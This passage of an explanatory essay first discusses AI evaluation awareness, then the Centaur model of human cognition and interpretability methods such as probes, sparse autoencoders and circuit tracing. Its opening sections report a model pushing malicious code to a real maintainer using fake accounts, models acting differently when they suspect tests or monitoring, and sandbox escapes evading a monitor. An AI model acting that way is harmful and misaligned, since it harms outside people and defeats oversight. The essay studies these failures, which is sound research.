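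This calculation is pessimistic, because an agent might note that it could be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, and 43% of transcripts reached it, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic has therefore measured s in some detail but has hardly estimated a − b.

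Sorting runs by whether the model suspected a test may also get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the December findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. For example, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. A model that can do that much unwritten work can presumably also notice a test without mentioning it in writing.

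### Telling the model that its target is real

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access switched on. The model tried to get malicious code into a real maintainer's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this the most severe case in the incident. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

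Mythos 5 might have stopped if it had known that the maintainer and the internet were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* without looking at the model's activations. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements implying or explicitly stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to produce the responses to its actions so that nobody could be harmed.

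The additions made no difference to the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued attacking in all 25 runs, so its true attack rate in that situation is above about 89%, by the same reasoning as for clean trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts that made the attack harmful, but it did not always prevent the attack.

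The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of its task, but it kept attacking when left to continue. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed clear gaps.

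People also answer questions one way and act another. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to the same places, more than 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. His questionnaire would have led him to expect far more refusals than he met, while a developer who gave one to Mythos 5 would have made the opposite error and expected far too few attacks. Jose and Stastny found a similar gap when the model they had taught to approve of reward hacking became more misaligned after further training.

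One possible reason for the gap is that training may have taught Mythos 5 to judge harm correctly when asked directly, but not during a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model's conclusions depend on what would let it finish the task. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited timestamps from 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the year was 2026. When they questioned it after each step, it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on. The outputs fit both explanations, and the researchers say they would need details of the training to test these properly.

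In a larger study, the same team put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. These figures are hard to interpret because they may overstate the danger if a model attacks believing that its surroundings are fake and no harm will result, or understate it if a model holds back because it recognises a test of its alignment. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified that purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked, as Orne would have done. The newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often.

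The institute therefore can't tell whether the newer Claude models are better aligned or better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours the first explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four separate cases, attributes a decline in biased reasoning to updated training. Both causes could be at work, and either could produce a falling attack rate in tests.

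### What more realistic evidence restores

A behavioural engineer can answer much of this without examining the network's internals. One way is to make the test look more like real use, with the aim of making the model as likely to suspect a test in one setting as in the other. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that developers need realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. Models sometimes suspect a simulation in real use too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model expressed awareness of a simulation in the company's real internal traffic. This is partly why they recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

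Testers can also learn from failures they did not foresee. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in its incidents. It has since added a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. The exercise covers a situation missing from the earlier tests, but a model may come to recognise it as a test too.

Where testers can't make suspicion equal, they can vary it by running the same scenario with and without signs of a test and comparing the results. If behaviour stays the same even though the signs change the model's suspicion, then a is close to b and the suspicion matters little. Cheema calls this property evaluation invariance. But a model may ignore the signs, so finding no difference could mean either that it behaves consistently or that the manipulation failed to change its suspicion.

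A developer can test a new model on the mix of situations found in real use by replaying records of past work. The developer removes the old model's next step and has the new model supply it, so the test cases include requests no tester would have invented. OpenAI has used a method of this kind, which it calls deployment simulation, on its internal coding traffic to forecast misaligned behaviour. A test of a single reply can match real use very closely. If the new model acts differently from the old one, however, the record no longer shows what would have happened next, and the developer has to simulate it. Järviniemi and colleagues started from a real transcript and still had this problem. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replayed incident because it showed too much awareness of the simulation.

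Monitoring after release measures a system's behaviour under real conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the Volkswagen discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, without reading the software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release tests are still necessary, but that control should rely mainly on staged release, live data and incident handling. Staged release limits how many people are exposed to a failure that the tests missed, but some failures will happen before anyone can learn from them.

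Monitors can also miss failures. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified. In the December tests, the institute asked models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

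Monitoring can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. If a developer monitors all real use as closely as the tests, a model that behaves well only when monitored will still behave well for its users. This doesn't apply to a copy that someone runs without the monitor.

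## Does predicting human behaviour explain the mind?

Psychologists who rejected behaviourism still tested their theories by prediction, but most wanted to explain the mind. In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), the American psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued, mainly on statistical grounds, that the field should put prediction first. They complained that psychologists had built intricate theories of mental mechanisms that predicted little of what people do, or whose predictive accuracy nobody had measured. Unlike Watson and Skinner, they did not object to theories about inner states, and they expected better prediction to lead eventually to better explanations.

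### Fitting the noise

A model overfits when it captures chance patterns in the data used to build it, which won't recur in new data. Suppose a psychologist measures ten traits in 50 students and uses them to account for exam marks, although none of the traits is related to marks. The usual method, linear regression, finds the weights for the traits that best fit those 50 students' marks. By chance alone, the model will appear to explain an average of about 20% (10/49) of the variation in their marks. If she applies the same weights to new students, her squared errors will typically be about a quarter larger than if she had guessed the average mark for everybody.

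Yarkoni and Westfall pointed out that researchers can overfit without a complicated model. A psychologist who compares two groups on 20 unrelated measures, with a 5% risk of a false positive on each, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference where none exists. If she reports only that one, she has fitted her analysis to the noise, and another laboratory probably won't find the same difference. In a project published in 2015, researchers repeated 100 psychology studies. While 97% of the original studies had reported a significant result, only 36% of the repeats did.

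People who work in machine learning guard against overfitting by testing a model on data they didn't use to build it. Yarkoni and Westfall wanted psychologists to do this routinely and to use larger samples. They accepted that the most predictive model may not be the truest. For example, if a trait has a real but tiny effect on marks, estimating its weight from 50 students can add more error to the predictions than leaving it out. They thought explanation and prediction were compatible in principle but often conflicted in practice.

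Testing on new people shows whether a result was due to luck in the original sample, but not whether it reflects an uninteresting pattern that runs through all the data, such as a tendency to press the same key twice in a row.

### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took the prediction-first approach much further than psychologists could have in 2017. They built Centaur, a language model that they say can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in words. They first transcribed 160 psychology experiments into a collection called Psych-101, which covers 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. It might include instructions to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, followed by every choice and the points won or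 lost.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and added 0.15% as many new ones. Training adjusted the new weights to make the participants' choices more probable, given everything earlier in the transcript. Errors in predicting the rest of the text didn't count. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor, and further passes led to overfitting.

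To score a model, Binz and colleagues took the probability p that it gave to each choice a person made, and averaged −ln p. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 1 scores 0, and one that guesses between two options scores 0.69. Lower is better. They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, then moved on to experiments that were missing from the training data:

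| Test | Centaur | Llama before the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law-school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

With new participants, Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one of the experiments compared. The test with a new cover story used the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular one of two places, where a second choice may earn a reward. Centaur had trained on a version with spaceships, and the new version had magic carpets. Another test used a game with three slot machines, while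 the training data included only games with two or more than three.

Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur by itself, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In a two-machine game, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In the two-step task, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, others plan using what they know about where each choice leads, and many do both. Centaur's simulated participants showed a similar mixture.

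The comparison may overstate Centaur's advantage a little. In the tests on new participants, the researchers gave each specialised model one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could learn individual habits from a person's earlier choices. For the game with three machines, they took the specialised model's parameters from a game with two, and that model's score of 0.98 was not much better than guessing among three options (1.10). Even so, predicting new people's behaviour in changed experiments takes much more than memorising the training data, and it is the kind of success that Yarkoni and Westfall wanted from psychologists.

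### Remembering 256 digits

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur never faced severe tests and that the most basic limits of human cognition do not constrain it. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a *Science* news report, their own tests showed that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond in a reaction-time test.

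Both results have simple explanations. A transformer can access every digit in its prompt, so it does not need to hold them in a small memory. Centaur treats reaction times as text. Some transcripts in Psych-101 record that a participant pressed a key "in 381.0ms", and Centaur can write any such number, however long its own calculation takes.

Binz and colleagues claimed that Centaur covers any experiment expressible in words, which includes asking volunteers to remember 256 digits, even if nobody does this in practice. They also suggested using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people. A psychologist who used it to decide how many digits to include in a memory test could get a useless answer, even though Psych-101 includes tests of this kind.

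Oh and Linzen (2026) describe a similar problem in research on reading. Language models are now much better than people at predicting the next word, partly because they know far more and remember the preceding text almost perfectly. As a result, their predictions increasingly diverge from human ones. This is harmless or even desirable for most uses of AI, but a model of a human reader should have similar limits on knowledge and memory to a person.

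Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently. The comparison illustrates the general point that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The digit test supports a stronger conclusion, because Centaur's behaviour on it differs from people's in a way that rules out a memory with human limits.

### Behaviour "sans cognition"

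Bowers and colleagues say that even if Centaur had passed the digit test, it would still be unclear what psychologists had learned, because successful prediction does not imply successful explanation. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Not Even Wrong*. They call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition" because it proposes no mechanisms of thought.

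Orr and colleagues contrast Centaur with Soar and ACT-R, two long-running computer models that specify how memory, learning and decision-making work together. Theories like these rule out some kinds of behaviour. No serious one allows memories of events to become more available as time passes, for example, or lets people remember longer lists of words better than shorter ones. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could reproduce such patterns as easily as real ones if trained on them. They also say Centaur "isn't even wrong", because if its predictions had been no better than chance, the fault might lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the transformer design or any of the 70 billion weights, and none of these is a claim about the human mind.

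This is a good argument against treating Centaur itself as a theory, but Binz and colleagues don't quite do that. They present the model as a step towards a unified theory, and Binz told BBC Science Focus that the ultimate goal is to understand human cognition (*This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*). Orr and colleagues praise Psych-101 and recommend using Centaur for prediction where mistakes would do little harm. The remaining dispute is over whether Centaur can lead to a theory.

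Brain scans gave Binz and colleagues one possible way to get from predicting behaviour to explaining the mind. Centaur's activations predicted the brain activity of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did, although Centaur's fine-tuning had used only behavioural data. But to relate the activations to brain activity, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each person and brain region. Orr and colleagues argue that this measures something weaker than a shared mechanism. A brain and a network that both keep track of the same task will contain related information, even if they use it differently.

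### Taking away the task

Other critics suspect that Centaur ignores much of the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still predicted people much better than the specialised models did. It might have worked out the missing information from the rest of the transcript, however. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore made more drastic changes to the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. The two researchers, from Zhejiang University in China, tried three versions:

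- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what each person saw, chose and won.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J, whatever the rest of the text contained.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of keys that the person had pressed.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without the instructions and with the misleading ones. With only the keys, it beat them on two. It did best with the original text, so it does use some information about the task. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

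The instruction to always output J is a weaker test of Centaur than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant will do next, which is different from obeying instructions. If a transcript opens with an instruction to always choose J but then shows the participant pressing I half the time, the participant is ignoring the instruction, and it is reasonable to predict that they will press I again.

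The version with only the keys is more revealing because a model can score well on it without knowing what the task was. If people repeated their previous key press 80% of the time, a model that knew only this would score 0.50, well below the 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). This habit would be a real fact about people, and a behavioural engineer would gladly use it. But in one of the four tasks, people learn which trees grow best in which garden. A psychologist studying this wants to know how people use the evidence about trees, and a good score that comes from their keyboard habits doesn't explain that.

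Liu and Ding call the problem overfitting, but it differs from the overfitting that Yarkoni and Westfall described. Habits of this kind would carry over to new participants, so testing on a held-out 10% of participants would not expose the shortcut. Ding makes a similar point in the Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. In the same article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute notes that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and have not refuted the broader programme, but he thinks they have shifted the burden of proof. The Centaur team had not answered Live Science's questions about the test when the article appeared.

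In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training on human choices was needed. They gave five ordinary language models a document about the rewards in the two-step task, with no further training, and obtained scores of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). The comparison is rough, because they estimated the models' probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, while Binz and colleagues read Centaur's probabilities directly. The result is weaker still because the document included the current trial's reward, which people doing the task learn only after they have chosen. When the researchers removed that reward, scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the level of guessing, for the two models whose results they report.

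Da Pelo and colleagues are more convincing about reaction times. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer to choose when Centaur was less certain what they would choose, and treated this as success on a second kind of data. Psychologists already knew that people slow down when a choice is more uncertain. A model that gets the choice probabilities right will therefore predict reaction times too, so the finding adds little independent evidence about how people think.

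They also compared Centaur's design with standard theories of how people do the two-step task, and gave it 0.17 out of 1 for structure. Centaur can keep information from the first choice until the reward, but its memory isn't limited in the way human memory is, and its weights don't change during the task. They gave it no credit for planning either, because it has no explicit component that combines the chance of reaching each place with the value of going there. That judgement goes beyond their evidence, because training can build such a calculation into a network without anyone specifying it. Finding out whether Centaur does this calculation would require studying its activations.

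### Using a predictor to improve a theory

A predictor can be useful to a theorist who has no idea how it works. In the magic-carpet experiment, where lower scores are better, guessing would score 0.69, the specialised model scored 0.61 and Centaur scored 0.51. Centaur's score shows that an improvement of at least 0.18 over guessing is possible, and the specialised model achieves less than half of that. The specialised model therefore misses some regularity in people's choices, though some of what it misses may be keyboard habits. Without Centaur, a psychologist might have attributed the gap to the randomness of human choice.

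Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths introduced scientific regret minimisation in 2020 as a method for finding what a theory has missed. Many of the choices that a theory gets wrong are ones that nobody could have predicted, such as slips of the finger, and the method uses an accurate predictor to filter these out. If the theory and the predictor both gave a person's choice a probability of 10%, the choice was probably a fluke, but if the predictor gave it 80%, the theory has missed something. Such a predictor usually needs a large dataset from the same experiment, but Binz and colleagues were able to use Centaur on a study with fewer than 100 participants.

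In that study, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices in words. One of its suggestions was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if the numbers are equal, follow the best expert who distinguishes between the products. The researchers turned this into a formula and compared it with the alternatives by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of misfit:

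AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here L is the probability that a model gives to all the observed choices together, and k is the number of parameters fitted to the data. A lower score is better, and each extra parameter adds two points to offset the advantage a more flexible model has in fitting noise. The score depends on the number of choices, so it is useful only for comparing models on the same data. The suggested strategy scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study, but Centaur did better still with 72.5.

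Binz and colleagues then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert favoured it, or at least that was the pattern. For example, experts 1 and 4 liked product A, experts 2, 3 and 4 liked product B, and the person chose A. The researchers therefore replaced the strict order of the two rules with a blend. Counting gives every expert a weight of 1. Following the best expert gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so that no number of worse experts can outvote a better one. The blend uses

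weight = σ × (best-expert weight) + (1 − σ) × 1

where σ is a number between 0 and 1 for each person. With σ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. Product A then gets 1.21 points and product B gets 1.09, so the person should lean towards A. The revised model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and it fits on one line.

This is Binz and colleagues' best answer to their critics. It works even if Centaur's mechanism is nothing like a human one, because Centaur's predictions only have to show where the theory fails. Lin (2023), in *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, expected an earlier dispute about neural networks to prompt attempts to reconcile predictive and explanatory models, and this is a good example. But people still had to read the ten cases and think of the change. The revised model also needs a test on new participants, because it was scored on the same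 people whose choices suggested the revision. AIC penalises the extra parameter but not the search that led to it, though luck is unlikely to explain a 110-point drop from such a simple change.

Binz and colleagues conclude from the revised model that people combine two rules of thumb rather than weighting the ratings and adding them. But the blend is itself a weighted sum. The original study's version of weighted adding used the experts' accuracies, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, as the weights, and the data are evidence against those weights but not against weights that fall more steeply from the best expert to the worst. If the experts make their mistakes independently, the statistically correct weight for an expert who is right with probability v is ln(v/(1 − v)). Scaled so that the first is 1, these weights are 1, 0.63, 0.39 and 0.18, which are close to those of the blend for σ = 0.9. Somebody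 who blends two crude rules would therefore make similar choices in this experiment to somebody who approximates the correct calculation.

A new experiment could test whether people blend the two rules or weigh the experts by their accuracy. Suppose the experts were right 75%, 70%, 65% and 60% of the time. Their order is the same, so a person who blends the two rules with σ = 0.9 should still lean towards product A. The correct weights would now be 1, 0.77, 0.56 and 0.37, which give A 1.37 points and B 1.70, so a person who weighs the experts by their accuracy should switch to B.

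## How is a mechanism found and tested in a brain or a neural network?

An experiment on choices can favour one rule over another, but a mechanist also wants to know which parts of the system carry out the rule. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) set an influential standard for such accounts in philosophy of science. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, such as a receptor on a neuron, and activities are what they do, such as binding to a chemical. When one neuron signals to another, for example, it releases a chemical that diffuses across a small gap, binds to receptors on the second neuron and changes that neuron's voltage. In a complete description of the form A → B → C, each arrow stands for a known activity.

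### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. Biologists need a way to identify which parts of the worm are involved in this behaviour. Under Carl Craver's proposed test, mutual manipulability, changing what a relevant part does should change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour should change what the part does. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), who criticise the test, describe it as widely received.

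Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, list three kinds of experiment that biologists combine. For a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML, they are:

- Silence the neuron, tap the worm's head, and see whether it still retreats.
- Stimulate the neuron without a tap, and see whether the worm retreats.
- Tap the head, and record the neuron while the worm retreats.

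The critics objected to the second half of Craver's test. To find out whether one thing affects another, an experimenter must change the first without directly changing the second. But the neuron's firing is part of the retreat, so nobody can change the retreat as a whole to see whether this affects the firing. Craver and his co-authors agree that a whole can't cause its own parts, but they answer that in the third experiment the biologist actually changes the tap, which comes before the firing. Together, the experiments show that the neuron lies causally between the tap and the retreat.

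They also added a condition called matching, which requires the activity that an experimenter produces in the part to be of the same kind and strength as the activity that occurs naturally. Extreme stimulation of the ALML neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm's head makes it fire faster and never kills it.

Passing the test is sufficient to show that a part belongs to the mechanism, but not necessary. If a second neuron takes over whenever the first becomes inactive, the worm will still retreat, even though the first neuron normally causes the retreat. Craver and colleagues therefore treat a mixed result as inconclusive.

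### Do the Hodgkin-Huxley equations explain anything?

In 1952 the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief spike in voltage by which a neuron signals. They had experimented on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre thick enough to work on. They found that sodium ions flow in and raise the voltage, and then potassium ions flow out and lower it. How easily each kind of ion can cross the membrane depends on the voltage, which the flows themselves change. The total current is

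I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴ (V − VK) + gNa m³h (V − VNa) + gL (V − VL)

The first term covers the charge stored on the membrane, and the others cover the currents of potassium, sodium and other ions. In the potassium term, V − VK is the force driving the ions across, and gK n⁴ is the conductance, which measures how easily they cross. The number n lies between 0 and 1 and changes with the voltage. The conductance is 6% of its maximum when n is 0.5 and 66% when n is 0.9.

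The equations predicted the size and timing of the spike very accurately, although nobody yet knew about ion channels, the pores that let the ions through. Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen n⁴ because it fitted their measurements and was easy to calculate with. They pointed out that n⁴ would make sense if potassium could cross the membrane only when four particles in it were all in the right place, each with probability n. But they warned that the equations' success was no evidence for this mechanism, because very different equations would probably have worked equally well. Later research showed that the potassium channel does have four subunits that change shape as it opens, though they don't move across the membrane as Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined.

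Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that Hodgkin and Huxley's model described the action potential without explaining it. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted where the planets would appear, and a barometer can predict sunny weather, but neither explains what it predicts. Explanations are useful in practice, he argues, because they show when a regularity will fail. He cites experiments in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing so after the tube was turned over, which made the trap harmless, so they had apparently learned a rule without understanding why it worked.

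Levy replies in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that the model leaves out molecular detail deliberately. It explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of a great many small events, and the structure of each channel doesn't matter for that purpose. Hodgkin and Huxley themselves said that simple changes in permeability were "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had fitted.

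Hodgkin and Huxley's equations explain why the voltage rises and falls during a spike, as Levy argues, because the sodium and potassium currents are real and could be manipulated separately. But Craver is right that the equations only describe how the conductance changes. Explaining that change requires knowing how the ion channels work. A model can therefore explain a behaviour at one level and leave the level below unexplained, as most explanations of neural networks do.

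### Probes, removals and swaps

Kästner and Crook recommend that AI researchers borrow the strategies of the life sciences by dividing a system's behaviour into functions, locating each function in some part of the system, and manipulating the parts to check. A researcher can begin with a probe, which tests whether a network's activations contain a particular kind of information. To build one for Texas, she records the activations on many texts, some of them about Texas, and fits a set of weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for the texts about Texas and low for the others. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about Texas.

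The network may still not use that information. One of the price-adding networks described earlier had a hidden unit for the difference between the prices, although it output only their sum. A probe could read the difference perfectly from that unit, but deleting the unit would not change the output.

Researchers therefore intervene to test whether a network uses the information in an activation. One way is to remove the activation, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on something in that activation, though not necessarily anything specific to the question. Similarly, a worm deprived of oxygen won't retreat from a tap, even though oxygen isn't what turns touch into movement.

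Swapping activations is a more specific test. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and another asks the same question about Oakland. If copying an activation from the Oakland run into the Dallas run makes the network answer "Sacramento", that activation carried something about California or its capital, and later layers used it. Damage alone would be very unlikely to produce that answer. Chen and colleagues used this method to find where in a network a user's opinion caused a wrong answer. But an activation carries many pieces of information at once, and the swap doesn't show which of its numbers mattered or what they stand for.

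### Sparse autoencoders

A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern across many units, but the patterns then overlap. Suppose a network has only two units and represents "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "boat" as (0.8, 0.6). An activation of (1.6, 1.2) could mean 1.6 of "cat" plus 1.2 of "dog", or 2 of "boat".

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for such patterns without anyone telling it which concepts to expect. It approximates each activation h as a sum of learned patterns d1, d2 and so on, with strengths f1, f2 and so on that can't be negative. In a common version, training minimises

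‖h − (f1d1 + f2d2 + …)‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + …)

The first part penalises errors in the approximation, and the second penalises the use of many patterns, so that most strengths are zero for any one text. In the example, both readings fit the activation exactly, but "cat" and "dog" have a total strength of 2.8 and "boat" has a strength of only 2, so training favours "boat".

Each learned pattern is a proposed feature, which researchers label by reading the texts in which it is strongest. The pattern itself can be wrong, since the text might really have been about a cat and a dog. The label can also be too narrow if a feature that looks like "Texas" in a sample of texts responds to something broader. An intervention can then test whether the proposed feature has the effects its label suggests.

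### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Circuit tracing is a method for showing how one feature leads to another, which a list of features doesn't show. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed it on an 18-layer language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

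One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". A person would probably reason in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have given the same answer because it had memorised a link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" from similar sentences in its training text.

The researchers first built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the units that process information at each position in the text. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses few features at a time. It doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt they added error terms to make up the difference. They also copied the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions, from the original run and held them fixed. They could then calculate how much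 each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer. They represented these contributions as arrows in a diagram called an attribution graph, then removed the minor arrows and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for saying a capital together activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use both routes at once.

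All this concerns the replacement model, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a set of hypotheses about the original. To test them, they suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself:

| Suppressed group | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" hardly changes | Not described separately |
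| "say a capital" | "say Austin" weakens | Words that aren't capitals |

The researchers then replaced the intermediate step. They analysed a prompt about Oakland in the same way and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't account for the new answer. The swap shows that the model can get from a represented state to its capital, and that this route was strong enough to determine the answer.

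The experiments resemble those on the worm. Changing the city in the prompt changes the intermediate features, and changing those features changes the answer. Their weak point is how well the interventions match the network's normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength, which takes the network further from its normal state than switching them off. Some other swaps worked only with unusually strong injections, especially when the replacement wasn't a US state. Disruption alone is unlikely to produce an answer as precise as "Sacramento", but this result doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer comes from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut.

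The graph also leaves out part of the mechanism, because it uses the attention patterns without explaining how the model produced them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are the successful ones.

### Adding on a clock

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered a much more complete algorithm from a small network, a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network added numbers from 0 to 112 and wrapped around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but became accurate on the rest only much later.

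The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is an angle of 270° and 5 is an angle of 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score based on terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. A single slow rotation (k = 1) would hardly separate the candidates, because the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network therefore combines five faster rotations, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

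Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activations, and tested them by removing frequencies. Removing the five frequencies ruined the network's answers, but removing the others slightly improved them. They also saw the mechanism develop gradually during training while accuracy on new pairs was still poor, much as Tolman's unrewarded rats learned a maze with little sign of it in their behaviour.

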